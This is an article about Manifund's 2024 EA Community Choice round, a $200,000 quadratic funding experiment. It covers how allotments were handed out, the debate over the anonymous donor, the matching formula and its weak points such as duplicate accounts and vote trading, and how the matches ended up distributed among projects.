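# EA Community Choice: Manifund's 2024 quadratic funding round

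## Who paid for the round and who could give

EA Community Choice was a $200,000 funding round for projects that serve the effective altruism community. A single anonymous donor paid for it, and Manifund, a US charity whose public website lets projects ask for money, ran it in August and September 2024. Manifund gave half of the money to members of the community, in amounts of $100 to $800, to donate to projects of their choice. It used the other half to match those donations, with a formula that favours projects with many donors over projects with a few large ones.

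Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members work on and donate to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes from pandemics or advanced AI. Many of them know one another through local groups, conferences and a discussion site, the EA Forum. Most of the movement's money comes from a few very rich donors. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund made grants to many EA projects until the exchange collapsed in November 2022 and its customers' losses turned out to result from fraud. People in the movement have since been warier of donors.

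Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, works much like Kickstarter for charitable projects. Anyone can post a proposal, and donors fund the ones they like. Its main programme is regranting, in which a donor gives Manifund money and divides it among chosen experts, who make the grants and explain them in public. Manifund raised about $3 million in 2023 and paid out about $2.6 million, according to its October 2024 newsletter *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*. By late 2026, by its own count, it had paid $18 million to 520 projects. Austin Chen, its co-founder and chief executive, signs his forum posts as Austin.

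The case for the round was that too few people decide where EA money goes. Austin (2024), in *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, named three grantmakers that make most of the decisions: Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He said that Manifund appreciated their work but suspected that local knowledge gets lost before it reaches them. Someone who has lived in a project's housing or gone to its meetups for years knows things about it that a grant officer would struggle to learn. The round asked such people to judge from their own experience which projects had helped them. The announcement gave no example, however, of a good project that the large funders had missed.

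### The money and the dates

Half of the $200,000 went into allotments, which participants could give to projects in the round but not withdraw. The other half went into the matching pool. Manifund kept the pool in a separate account, named *EA Community Choice*, and the account's public ledger shows the pool arriving as one deposit of $100,000.

Project registration opened on 13 August 2024. Manifund had planned to release the allotments on 20 August, close the giving at the end of the month and match the gifts from 1 September. According to its *EA Community Choice* page, people could instead claim their money from 21 August, and donations locked on 3 September. By the time Manifund revised that page, more than 50 projects had signed up and more than 350 people had registered an interest in giving. Paying the projects took longer, and Manifund was still wrapping up in October.

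### Who got an allotment

Anyone could claim $100 by filling in a two-minute form. Each of seven roles added another $100, so that a person who held all of them had $800 to give:

- Donor: had taken the pledge of the charity Giving What We Can to donate 10% of income.
- Organizer: had organised any EA group.
- Scholar: had at least 100 karma on the EA Forum, where karma is a score built from other users' votes.
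- Volunteer: had volunteered at an EA Global or EAGx conference, at Future Forum, or at Manifest, a festival that Manifund helps to organise.
- Worker: worked full time at an EA organisation or on an EA grant.
- Senior: had done any of these things before 2022.
- Insider: had opened a Manifund account before August 2024.

When Lorenzo Buonanno asked on the EA Forum how Manifund would check all this, Austin answered that he would rely on self-reports, and perhaps take a quick look to see that a person existed. He wasn't worried because he trusted the community, the sums were small, a cheater could at worst direct more money than they deserved, and Manifund reserved the right to change the rules if people exploited them. Manifund would also watch sign-ups for duplicate accounts, and others could spot odd patterns because all giving was public. For a future round, he suggested having participants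 deposit $10 of their own money, which they would lose if caught lying.

Austin presented the bonuses as a way to recognise the different ways people contribute, and called the round "more democratic than technocratic". But the roles that earned bonuses overlap a good deal. Someone who has worked at an EA organisation since 2021 gets both the Worker and Senior bonuses, and has quite likely volunteered at a conference as well. The bonuses therefore reflected depth of involvement more than variety, and gave the most involved people eight times a newcomer's budget.

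The cap on the total probably mattered more. Manifund gave out allotments first come, first served until the $100,000 was gone. That was enough for 125 people at $800 each, or 1,000 at $100 each. If the 350 people who had registered early averaged two bonuses, or $300 each, their allotments alone would have come to $105,000. Austin does not seem to have expected a rush. On 20 August he told one forum user, Melanie Brennan, that people could keep claiming at any time before the matching. A week later another user, Jason, reported arriving too late for funds that "ran out within hours". Arepo (2024) says in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* that he received $600, but the money had gone before his partner could claim any.

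So the free money went to people involved in EA who happened to be watching Manifund closely on the right day. That was a poor way to choose donors for a round meant to draw on local knowledge. The members of a small group in Latvia or Nigeria know it best, and there is no particular reason to think they check the EA Forum every few hours. Latecomers could give only money they already had, as Jason did with a Manifund balance that someone else had provided.

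### What the money could go to

Manifund had no strict definition of a community project. A project could qualify by helping people learn about EA, connect with others in it or increase their impact, and it did not have to identify itself with EA. The announcement's examples included university groups, coworking spaces, forecasting software, podcasts and AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers. Projects already raising money on the site could join as they were. When Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the Berkeley venue Lighthaven, asked in a comment on Manifund's LessWrong post whether it had to apply again, Austin added its existing page to the round. Discontinued initiatives could also receive funding, which Manifund was willing to pay to the organisations that had run them.

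The $800 ceiling applied only to allotments. People could add as much of their own money as they liked, and those gifts also drew on the matching pool and, for US donors, earned a tax deduction. Manifund's October newsletter reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had given $32,000 to one project. Participants could spread an allotment over several projects and change their minds until donations locked. Manifund left open whether to let participants pay to take money away from a project they thought harmful, but leaned against it because it feared bad feeling and extra complexity.

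Participants could give to their own projects if they said so in a comment on the project's page, though some later objected to the practice. Brad West wrote on 22 August that he could give to other people's projects on the website but not to his own, and a user named Elizabeth had the same trouble two days later.

A project had to ask for at least $500, though it could set a higher minimum. Jason said Manifund chose the $500 floor for operational reasons. Manifund generally decided whether to approve a grant only after the project had reached its minimum and its organiser had signed a grant agreement. It vetted projects lightly. Austin said he read the proposal to see that it was charitable under US law, then searched briefly online for the recipient. Jason asked whether Manifund would catch an applicant who falsely claimed a Yale law degree, and Austin conceded that he might well miss it,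 though he was less likely to for a large grant. He relied partly on the public to raise concerns, and said these had led Manifund to pause two of its roughly 160 grants so far.

Manifund suggested, but did not require, that participants reward a project for the value they had already got from it rather than for its plans, an approach known as retroactive funding. This fits the reason for the round, since ordinary members know firsthand how projects have benefited them.

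### The argument over the anonymous donor

Manifund's announcement said only that the $200,000 came from an individual in the EA community who did not wish to be named for now, and that the donor was not FTX. When asked for more detail in the comments, Austin described the donor as a committed effective altruist who had been around the community for a while, whom he deeply respected, and who liked the idea of giving the community a voice.

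Patrick Gruban, who works in the part of EA that supports the movement itself and who wrote in a personal capacity, thought this put recipients at risk because they could not vet an anonymous donor themselves. They had to trust that Manifund had done so, and to the standard they would have used. He argued that EA organisations ought to be careful about this after FTX. He also thought some groups might not want to be associated with Manifest, which had been criticised for being "edgy".

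Gruban then did some of the checking himself, using documents Manifund had published. Board notes described the charity as technically underwater, with a shortfall of $42,789. A later overview no longer showed the deficit, but he suspected this was only because nobody had updated the asset figures. He saw no sign of an independent board, and found no due diligence checks in the operations document that was supposed to cover them. In one internal note, a staff member admitted that Manifund was loose with its accounting and kept everything in "one big pot". Gruban credited Manifund for publishing unflattering material and saw no sign of serious crime. Still, he thought there was a "moderate" chance that it would fail to pay out money it held for users, and said he would not take part in an EA-branded project that combined this level of governance with an anonymous donor.

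Most of the replies were about the size of the grants. Larks doubted that many organisations would do any legal checks for a small grant they might not receive, and thought that paying lawyers to look for an unspecified problem would be a poor use of donors' money. Jason guessed that most applicants could expect $10,000 or less, and said that charities do not normally vet gifts of that size. He said they would cash a cheque for about $5,000 without investigating who had signed it, unless the name was an obvious problem, such as a close relative of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. On this view, recipients were leaving to Manifund vetting that they would never have done themselves. Gruban answered that a few thousand dollars can be a large part of a small group's yearly income.

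Jason also considered what could go wrong. If the tax authorities stripped Manifund of its charitable status, Manifund and its donors would suffer, but groups that had already received grants would barely be affected. If the donor's money proved tainted, a bankruptcy estate could in principle demand it back, but below a certain sum the lawsuit would cost more than it recovered. Many people, Jason included, would feel obliged to return the proceeds of real fraud, but such cases are rare. The remaining risk was that Manifund would not pay, so it was sensible not to count on the money until it reached the bank. Manuel Allgaier, a former organiser in the movement, thought the reputational risk was also very low, and worried more that community builders were becoming too timid.

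Neel Nanda, who makes grants through Manifund's regranting programme, said he knew the identity of the programme's anonymous donor, who had given Manifund $1.5 million in 2023, and saw no red flags. He then clarified that this might not be the person who paid for EA Community Choice. Only Austin vouched for this round's donor in the thread.

The two sides ended up closer than they began. Gruban accepted that the legal risk was low and said it would not keep him from taking part. Nanda accepted that recipients had reason to consider Manifund's tolerance for risk, which Jason thought high even by EA standards, before taking its money. Gruban would have been happier with an anonymous gift through Open Philanthropy, because of its record of vetting. He still worried that if Manifund collapsed, or the donor turned out to be disreputable, it would look as though EA had learned nothing from FTX,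 though he allowed that he might have drawn too strong a lesson from that affair. The replies about legal risk seem right for sums this small, but they do not really answer his worry about reputation, because that harm would fall on the movement rather than on the group that received the money.

Manifund did pay out the matching pool, so the worst of Gruban's fears did not come true in this round. Later events gave more support to his doubts about its judgement and bookkeeping. Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that the charity had hired the former head of Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm. Ellison had pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy and gone to prison (Derschowitz, 2026, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*). She had already worked at Manifund for two months under the pseudonym "Carol". Austin wrote that he believed in redemption and that she had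 been useful, because a tool she built to reconcile the accounts had found several wrongly recorded transactions, in five to six figures. One reader, Cate Hall, replied that the hire showed "truly terrible judgment" and would probably damage other EA organisations as well, which is close to the harm Gruban had described.

Manifund also faces an FTX claim itself. In comments after the hire, Austin said the Future Fund had given Manifund $500,000 for a programme in which successful users of Manifold, a prediction market, chose charities to receive donations. Manifund had distributed most of the money and offered to return the rest to the FTX estate, but it and the estate were still in litigation. He estimated that Manifund had about $400,000 not committed to donors or projects, enough to run for three to six months. The case is unrelated to whoever paid for the 2024 round, but it fits Jason's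 account of who bears the risk, since the sum was large enough to be worth suing over and the intermediary ended up in court.

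## How the matching formula worked

Manifund divided the matching pool using a formula called quadratic funding. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed it for sponsors who want to support public goods, such as open-source software or news reporting, but don't know which ones people value. Private giving underfunds these goods because each person weighs the cost of a gift only against their own benefit, not the benefit to everyone else.

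For each project in EA Community Choice, the rule was to take the square root of every person's donation, add up the roots and square the total. If c is one person's donation, the project has a weight of (Σ√c)². Manifund then scaled the weights so that all the matches added up to the pool:

match = pool × (project's weight ÷ sum of all projects' weights)

Suppose three projects have each raised $100, from 25, 4 and 1 donors, and share a pool of $1,000.

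| Donors | Gift from each | Sum of roots | Weight | Match | Match after subtracting donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $4 | 50 | 2,500 | $833 | $889 |
| 4 | $25 | 20 | 400 | $133 | $111 |
| 1 | $100 | 10 | 100 | $33 | $0 |

The last column follows the textbook version from the original paper, where (Σ√c)² is a project's total funding, including donations, and the sponsor pays only the difference. Subtracting the $100 in donations from each weight leaves 2,400, 300 and 0, so a project with a single donor gets no match.

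Manifund's announcement and its page for the round both describe the version without the subtraction, in which the match is proportional to the square of the sum of the roots. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026), a guide from a platform that funds open-source software this way, gives the same rule. Manifund's ledger for the matching account lists only the payments, so it doesn't by itself show the calculation.

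The choice between the published rule and the textbook one matters most for projects with one dominant donor. Marc Andreessen, for example, gave $32,000 to one project. On its own, a gift of that size has the same weight under the published rule as 18 people giving $100 each, and no weight under the textbook rule. Once other people give to the same project, though, a very large gift raises the match considerably under either rule.

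Austin told participants more simply that the first $1 to a project earns the largest match, followed by the next $3, then the next $5. Each step adds one to the square root of the gift, so giving $9 counts three times as much as giving $1.

### Why the formula is supposed to be optimal

The argument starts with one donor deciding how much to give. Suppose a project receives F dollars in total, and this total is worth V(F) dollars to her. Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, so F = S². She chooses her gift c to maximize V(S²) − c.

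An extra dollar from her raises √c by about 1/(2√c), and raising S by that much increases S² by 2S times as much. Her dollar therefore brings the project S/√c dollars. She keeps giving until the benefit she gets from that extra funding equals the dollar she gave up:

V′(F) × S/√c = 1, or V′(F) = √c/S

Here V′(F) is what the last dollar of the project's funding is worth to her. By the equation, this value equals her share of the roots. The same is true for every other donor, and the shares add up to 1, so the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to all the donors combined. This is the right amount of funding, because with less, another dollar would produce more than a dollar of benefit, and with more, it would produce less.

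With 100 donors who give equal amounts, S/√c is 100, so an extra dollar from any of them raises the project's funding by $100. A donor who gains one cent from each dollar of the project's funding breaks even on that extra dollar. Without the match, she and the 99 others like her would give nothing, even though each dollar spent would be worth a dollar to the group.

### Where the round departed from the theory

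Manifund told participants that quadratic funding was a "theoretically optimal" way to divide matching money among public goods. The proof assumes that donors spend their own money and that a sponsor pays whatever subsidy the formula calls for. In this round, most participants were spending money allotted to them, and the matching pool was fixed at $100,000.

The first difference is that the 1 in the donor's equation is a dollar of her own money, while a participant with an allotment gives up only the chance to send that dollar to another project. Her gifts can show which projects she prefers, but not whether any of them is worth a dollar of her own. How much a participant gives up with each dollar also varies. Someone with $100 and ten projects she loves gives up a lot, while someone with $800 may have already covered his favourites. With these differences in the equation, projects backed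 mainly by people with small allotments get too little money compared with the rest. The square root reduces this effect, since the root of $800 is only 2.8 times the root of $100.

Manifund's suggestion that people reward value they had already received also departs from the theorem, which is about what the next dollar would be worth. A project that helped many people in 2019 may have little use for more money now.

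The fixed pool is a less serious problem. Buterin and colleagues expected sponsors to have limited budgets and proposed a variant in which a project receives α times the quadratic amount plus 1 − α times its total donations. When every project has many donors, the last dollar given to each is worth about 1/α dollars to the public. All the projects are then underfunded, but moving money between them would not help because the last dollar is worth about the same at each. This is the best defence of Manifund's wording, which claimed only that the formula distributes matching funds well.

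But the proof assumes that donors take α as given, whereas in a round that must spend its pool exactly, α depends on what everybody gives. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, an EA Forum critique by an economist who had co-written a paper on the mechanism, argues that such a round uses a different mechanism, to which the original efficiency proof does not apply.

Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, tried to supply the missing proof. Pasquini's rule divides a fixed pool in proportion to (Σ√c)², as Manifund's did, and Pasquini concludes that it tends towards the best use of limited funds. The model still assumes that donors spend their own money and fully know one another's preferences, and that the organiser keeps their donations instead of passing them on. I am also cautious about the proof itself.

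It assumes that everyone gives to every project as long as the gain covers the cost. With a fixed pool, a gift is worthwhile only if the donor values that project above the average of what the pool is funding, which can't be true of every project.

Researchers also disagree about how much quadratic funding depends on donors knowing one another's preferences. Buterin and colleagues assume donors have this knowledge but say their results don't rely heavily on it. The research described in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* found that the results do rely heavily on it, because the best gift depends on what others give, and when people have to guess, the outcome is generally inefficient. The sums are also hard to judge by instinct. If 1,000 people give $1 each to a project with an unlimited subsidy, it receives $1 million, and it would receive over $800 more if one of them gave $2 instead.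 Manifund reduced the guesswork by letting people revise their gifts until donations locked, and it promised to show current match rates on the site.

When questioned, Austin agreed that collusion "and especially usability" were problems with quadratic funding. He defended the choice without relying on the theorem, saying Manifund had picked quadratic funding to rally people interested in unusual funding mechanisms. It had been tested enough elsewhere to have a literature, but few people in EA had tried it. Those are reasonable grounds for an experiment, even if the result isn't optimal.

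### How to split a gift

Karla Still asked in a comment on the announcement whether there was a best way to spread donations. Another commenter, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, suggested giving project A $X for every $1 to project B if A would make X times as good use of extra money as B. He said that at that split, another cent to A would draw 1/X as much matching money as another cent to B, so the two would do equal good.

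The rule is wrong, because the match per extra dollar falls with the square root of a gift and not with the gift itself. Let S_A and S_B be the sums of roots that the two projects already have, and suppose the donor's gifts, a and b, are small in comparison. An extra dollar draws matching money in proportion to S_A/√a at one project and S_B/√b at the other. Counting only the matching money, she does best when X × S_A/√a = S_B/√b, which means splitting her money in the ratio

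a : b = (X × S_A/S_B)² : 1

If two projects are equally popular but one is twice as good, the right split of gifts between them is $4 to $1. If one is three times as good, the split is $9 to $1. Rheingans-Yoo's ratio is correct for the square roots of the gifts, which work like votes, but not for the dollar amounts.

Popularity matters as much as quality. If two projects are equally good but one already has three times the sum of roots, the donor should give it nine times as much. If project A is twice as good as project B but has half the sum of roots, she should split her money evenly. This rewards donors for adding to projects that others have already found, which is awkward for a round that was supposed to draw on local knowledge.

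A user called harfe challenged the rule with a small counterexample. Three donors have $1 each, and three charities, A, B and C, share a pool of $3. One donor gives to B and another to C. The third likes A and B equally and thinks C is useless, so under the rule she should give 50 cents each to A and B. The weights are then 0.5 for A, 2.91 for B and 1 for C, and A and B together get $2.32 of the pool. If she gives the whole dollar to B, the weights are 0, 4 and 1, and B alone gets $2.40.

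Rheingans-Yoo replied that his rule assumed an unlimited pool, and that the error would be small as long as each project was small compared with the pool. Neither defense works, because the rule fails even with an unlimited pool. In that case, the donor's charities would receive the weights themselves in dollars, or $4 if she concentrates her gift and $3.41 if she splits it. She does better by concentrating because B already has a donor and A has none.

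A fixed pool still matters when projects are small, because every dollar of match that one project gains comes from the others. A donor should therefore compare projects by how far their value per dollar exceeds the pool's average. If A is worth 3 per dollar, B is worth 2 and the average is 1, A's advantage over B is 2 to 1 rather than 3 to 2. If the two projects are equally popular, the donor's best split is then $4 to A for every $1 to B, instead of $2.25 to $1.

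Spreading money still makes sense for someone who likes many projects about equally, because ten gifts of $10 to equally popular projects draw roughly three times as much matching money as one gift of $100. Arepo and his partner spread their $600 widely partly for this reason, though they cared more about signalling support for each project. They sorted projects into three tiers and gave $100 to those they both thought stood out.

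### Duplicate accounts and traded votes

Because the formula gives more weight to donations spread across more donors, a person can increase a project's weight by pretending to be several people. If one person gives $800 to a project with no other donors, its weight is 800. If that person splits the same $800 equally across eight accounts, the weight is (8 × √100)², or 6,400, which is eight times as much.

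Buterin and colleagues consider fraud of this kind the more devastating threat, and say that without reasonable control over it the mechanism "simply cannot get off the ground". In their example, where α is 0.1, a fraudster who poses as 20 donors pays in $20 for every $40 that comes out. In Manifund's round, a cheater did not need to put in their own money, because each new account could claim a free $100 while the money lasted.

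Austin's reassurance that nobody could pocket the money was true of the allotments, but people could give to projects they ran. An organiser with several accounts could therefore have gained control of both the allotments and the match. The small sums were a likelier protection against this, along with Manifund checking, at least briefly, who was receiving a grant.

Collusion between real people is harder to define. Jason pointed out that offering to "give my project a token amount and I'll do the same for yours" would seem innocent to most people, but could reasonably count as corrupt under this formula. Suppose two organisers have $100 each to give, and each runs a project with ten other donors who gave $25 each. If both organisers give everything to their own project, each project has a weight of 3,600. If each moves $1 to the other's project, both weights rise to about 3,715. If each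 moves $50, both weights rise to 4,114, a 14% gain that reduces everyone else's matches.

Jason asked Manifund to spell out what it would allow. Neel Nanda replied that he had assumed such trades were basically fine, at least if each person also cared somewhat about the other's project, and agreed that explicit norms would help. Two well-informed people had understood the same rules differently. Manifund updated its page for the round after Jason's comment, but the page still doesn't mention trading.

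The original paper's argument that collusion should break down applies less well to Manifund's round. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each contribute $1,000, draw $1 million and share it equally. A member who secretly contributes nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the payout, so such groups should break down unless the members can watch one another. In Manifund's round, someone who broke a deal could not keep the money. Donations were also public, which helped Manifund spot fake accounts but let trading partners check that the other had paid.

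Quadratic funding is meant to build communities but works best among people without strong ties. That makes EA a poor fit, because many of the donors and organisers are friends or colleagues. When Lorenzo Buonanno asked about collusion, Austin said that Manifund had no clever tricks planned, but he mentioned Buterin's pairwise-bounded version as a possible remedy. It treats the subsidy as a sum over pairs of donors and limits how much any one pair can generate, so two people who keep supporting the same projects gain less each time. This would make vote trading and duplicate accounts less effective, but in a small community it would also penalise honest people who like the same things. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) examines a connection-oriented version alongside results from a crowdfunding platform.

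Buonanno also asked what would stop someone from telling hundreds of strangers on X to support a favourite project. Austin thought such campaigns were reasonable and hoped they would bring in new people. The formula makes them very effective, so a project's match could reflect the size of its organiser's following as well as how much the project had helped people.

### Paying to vote against a project

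Negative votes, which Manifund was inclined not to allow, have a use in theory. Buterin and colleagues show that if people can subtract the square root of a payment as well as add it, the formula still reaches the best level of funding when some projects do harm. Negative votes would also let anyone who noticed a fraud vote against it. Taken literally, the formula would give money to a project with only opponents, because the square of a negative number is positive. An organiser would have to set negative totals to zero before squaring them.

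Negative votes would have been powerful. The project in the first example, with 25 donors giving $4 each, has a weight of 2,500. One opponent spending $100, the same total as the 25 donors, would cut that by more than a third, to 1,600.

A fixed pool makes the problem worse because money taken from one project goes to the others, so participants would have reason to vote against good projects to help their favourites. Manifund was right to worry about bad feeling, but this incentive was a stronger argument for the same decision.

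## Which projects received the matching money

Manifund paid $99,230 of the $100,000 matching pool to 54 projects and left the other $770 in the matching account. The account's ledger doesn't include a reason. About two years later, Manifund recorded $96 coming into the account. A project testing messages about AI risk had received exactly that amount, so the $96 may have been a refund.

The seven largest matches were:

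| Project | What it does | Match | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the discussion site LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Lighthaven venue | $24,628 | 24.8% |
| Act I | Brings people and AI models together in group chats to study how the models behave | $14,830 | 14.9% |
| Connect For Animals | Helps people who oppose factory farming find events, groups and one another | $14,216 | 14.3% |
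| New Roots Institute | Teaches students about factory farming and trains some of them as advocates | $10,071 | 10.1% |
| Thrive Philanthropy | Funds work against factory farming in poorly funded regions | $3,133 | 3.2% |
| Animal Advocacy Africa | Builds the animal advocacy movement across African countries | $2,975 | 3.0% |
| 80,000 Hours | Advises people on careers that do good | $2,566 | 2.6% |

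The top four projects received 64% of the matching money, and the other 50 averaged $710 each. The median match across all 54 was about $480. The 27 projects with the smallest matches received $5,630 in total, less than a quarter of what Lightcone received. The smallest match was $26, for a series of forecasting meetups in Washington.

### The matches by cause

Sorting the projects by their main purpose gives these totals:

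| Cause | Projects | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | 12 | $43,568 | 43.9% |
| Animal advocacy | 14 | $38,827 | 39.1% |
| EA groups, careers, giving and workspaces | 16 | $11,535 | 11.6% |
| Forecasting | 6 | $2,590 | 2.6% |
| Conferences on AI and animals together | 2 | $2,029 | 2.0% |
| Other | 4 | $681 | 0.7% |

Some of these choices are debatable, and the choice of category for Lightcone affects the shares most. Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page describes a good deal of work on the infrastructure of the AI risk community, but LessWrong and Lighthaven also serve people with other interests. Counting Lightcone as a general community project would cut the AI share to 19% and raise the community share to 36%.

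Lightcone and Act I together received $39,458, and the ten other AI projects shared $4,110. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, received $1,501. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, received $703 to pay stipends to its local volunteers. WhiteBox Research received $575 for a fellowship in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The rest went to a set of explanatory videos and podcasts ($331), the debate show Doom Debates ($308), the AI governance research archive TAIGA ($265), an office for researchers in Serbia ($211), the project testing messages about AI risk ($96), a reading group ($64) and a YouTube channel on AI governance ($56).

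Without the top four projects, animal advocacy still received 41% of the matching money, but AI received only 12%. So animal advocacy had fairly broad support, while AI's large share came from two popular projects.

The groups that seemed to fit the purpose of the round best received little money. Five EA groups serving a city or a country (China, Abuja, New Zealand, Latvia and Sweden) received a total of $2,601, most of which went to China's group. The Latvian group received $107. Members of these groups may well have the local knowledge that the round was meant to draw on, but small groups have few potential donors.

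### Why the money was so concentrated

The main reason is that the formula squares the sum of the square roots of the gifts. Connect For Animals drew 51 gifts averaging $133, according to the public ledger of its founder, Steven Rouk. A project with five gifts of $133 would have raised about a tenth as much in donations, but its match would have been only about $160, roughly 1% of Connect's. Eight or nine gifts of that size would draw the median match of about $480, so most projects probably had no more than a handful of substantial donors.

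Connect For Animals received 51 gifts, the largest for $500. Of these, 27 were for exactly $100 or $200, the amounts allotted to people with no bonus and with one bonus. Many of the comments on its Manifund page came from people who already knew the project well, including a volunteer, its contract developer and a partner at another animal advocacy group who called Rouk a friend. Several other commenters praised Rouk personally.

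New Roots had a similar following. By early 2025 it had raised $5,460 apart from the match. Twenty-three of its donors, who gave $3,400 of that, left comments on its Manifund page, *New Roots Institute*. Sixteen of them gave exactly $100 or $200. Tanwi Wangikar, whose profile lists a job at the institute, and Danica Kubick, whose username includes the institute's name, each gave it their whole $200. Another donor wrote that he was supporting his sister's work. One participant, Jason, warned the institute that a low funding goal might reduce its match, and its organiser, Monica Chen, raised the goal.

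This broke no rules, and people who have worked with a group know it well. But a donor who comes because a friend runs a project may not have compared that project with the others.

The organisers gave their money quite differently. Rouk divided his $400 among 14 projects in gifts of $10 to $50 and gave nothing to Connect. Oliver Habryka gave $750 of his $800 to Lightcone, which he runs, and the other $50 to a forecasting tool. If the published formula applied, Habryka's $750 raised Lightcone's match by roughly $1,400, at the expense of the other projects.

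Lightcone would have come first even without that gift. The other donations it received around the time of the round included two of $1,000 and two of $600, but most were $100 or less. Lightcone already had a large audience through LessWrong, where Manifund had also advertised the round.

### How Act I got in

Act I's match depended on a decision by Austin. Its organiser, who goes by ampdot, runs an invite-only community on the chat service Discord where people and several AI models all talk with one another. Austin liked the proposal but removed it from the round because he doubted that research with a small, invited group counted as a community project. In the comments on Manifund's *Act I*, ampdot replied that the project brought new people into AI safety and, with 20 to 30 participants, was about the size of a small hackathon. Austin was persuaded that conversation between people was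 a larger part of the project than he had thought, and he returned it to the round.

Because Manifund defined community projects loosely, Act I was eligible and received 15% of the matching money. If Act I had not been in the round, every other project's match would have been about 18% larger.

Act I had more large donors than the animal groups. Scott Viteri gave it $3,200, four times the biggest allotment, and the user bds_4nt_3c_n8p paid in $1,000 and gave it all to Act I. Antra Tessera did the same, though perhaps after donations had locked. If the formula worked as published, Viteri's gift added about $2,500 to Act I's match, compared with about $155 if he had been its only donor.

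Act I also had many supporters. About 60 people besides ampdot and Austin commented on its page, many with only a line of encouragement, and several knew the project from Twitter. Viteri argued that it reached artists, musicians and writers whom AI alignment usually misses. Some commenters gave their own money. Textural Being made three gifts to Act I worth $486 and has never funded anything else on the site. Austin had hoped that campaigning would bring in new people, and here it did, though they seem to have come for this project rather than the round.

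It is hard to tell how much of Act I's match was due to small donors. Withdrawals in ampdot's ledger since around the time of the round total about $65,000, which is about $50,000 more than the match, so Act I must have received other large sums. If one of them arrived before donations locked, small donors were responsible for less of the match than the comments suggest.

### Do the payments fit the formula?

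Connect's and Lightcone's ledgers list individual gifts, which allows a rough check of the published rule. Lightcone's match was 1.73 times Connect's. Under the rule, the sum of the square roots of its gifts should be about 1.32 times Connect's, since 1.32² is roughly 1.73. The square roots of Connect's 51 gifts add up to 541, so Lightcone's should add up to about 712.

It is unclear which of Lightcone's gifts counted, because its page was already raising money before it joined the round and the ledger gives only approximate dates. After Habryka received his allotment, Lightcone received 46 gifts totaling $8,957, whose square roots add up to 548. Adding 16 slightly earlier gifts makes 62 gifts totaling $12,509, with a square-root sum of 768. The required 712 lies between the two sums. This is plausible because others could have claimed their money and donated before Habryka did, while some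 of the earliest gifts probably came before the round. Combining repeated gifts from one person would also lower the sum a little.

Lightcone had received two gifts of $5,000 some time before that. If Manifund had counted every gift on Lightcone's ledger up to the match, Lightcone's match would have been about 3.4 times Connect's, so Manifund evidently excluded those two gifts.

The matches for these two projects are also consistent with a simpler formula. If Manifund had divided the pool in proportion to dollars donated, Lightcone's match would have been between 1.3 and 1.8 times Connect's, and the actual ratio is within that range.

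*Democratising charity evaluations*, a project run by Arepo, had raised $501 on the site, according to Manifund. That total included a $29 match, so its donors gave at most $472. Connect raised about 14 times as much from donors but received 490 times the match. If matches had been proportional to donations, $472 would have drawn nearly $1,000. The published formula gives a match close to $29 if almost all of the $472 came from one person, for example if one donor gave $463 and another gave $9.

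Michael Chen, for example, gave $441 to the AI governance YouTube channel, whose entire match was $56. The same gift would have added about $950 to Connect's match.

It is hard to tell from the payments whether Manifund subtracted donations from the weights, as in the textbook formula. The subtraction would lower the weight of Connect, which had 51 donors, by only about 2%.

### The size of the round

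Manifund's page for the round gives a total of $978,000, nearly five times the $200,000 that the anonymous donor provided. The page doesn't explain the figure, but it almost certainly includes money that the projects raised outside the round. For some projects that is most of what they have raised:

| Project | Match | Donations around the time of the round | Everything raised on Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|
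| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 | $8,957 to $12,509 | About $254,000 |
| Connect For Animals | $14,216 | $6,788 | About $21,100 |
| New Roots Institute | $10,071 | At most $5,460 | $15,531 by early 2025 |
| Democratising charity evaluations | $29 | At most $472 | $501 |

Connect's total, which also appears in Manifund's *Animal welfare* list, comes almost entirely from the round, while most of Lightcone's comes from other donations. Lightcone has raised more than $200,000 on the site since it received its match, and the later entries in Habryka's ledger include two gifts of $50,000.

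The round therefore moved up to $100,000 in allotments, $99,230 in matches and an unknown amount of people's own money. That unknown amount was not trivial, since it included gifts such as Viteri's.

The page for the round also lists 340 participants. Manifund doesn't define the term, but if all of them had received allotments, the average would have been $294. Even Lightcone, which received at most 62 gifts in the round, would have had support from fewer than one in five participants. A project could win a large match without wide support if it had more supporters than the other projects.

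There are 79 projects on the same page and 78 on another list from Manifund. About 25 of them never received a payment from the matching account. One is probably Pro-Animal Future, an animal advocacy group. Rouk gave it $30 and also donated to 13 projects that did get matches. Projects could have missed out because nobody donated, because they fell short of their minimum, or because Manifund did not approve the grant, and some may have joined the page after the matching ended. The public record doesn't show which reason applies to Pro-Animal Future or the others.

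## What participants and Manifund concluded

The fullest public assessment of the round came from Arepo and his partner, who spent three evenings deciding where to send his $600. Each first marked every project yes, no or maybe on their own. They then talked until every project was a yes or a no, and either of them could vote to make a yes a standout, which earned it more money. Arepo posted their notes on the EA Forum on 16 September 2024, about two weeks after donations locked. The post covers the projects they funded, and a spreadsheet covers the ones they turned down. Arepo had asked Austin beforehand whether organisers would want such notes, warning that he wouldn't edit them to spare anyone's feelings, and Austin encouraged him to share them.

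Arepo thought the round was a great initiative that drew on the "latent wisdom of the crowd". His partner was surprised by how often the two of them disagreed. Their disagreement supports his point, because if two people who know each other well can judge the same proposals differently, a single grant officer's verdict on a small project shouldn't count for much.

### How they chose

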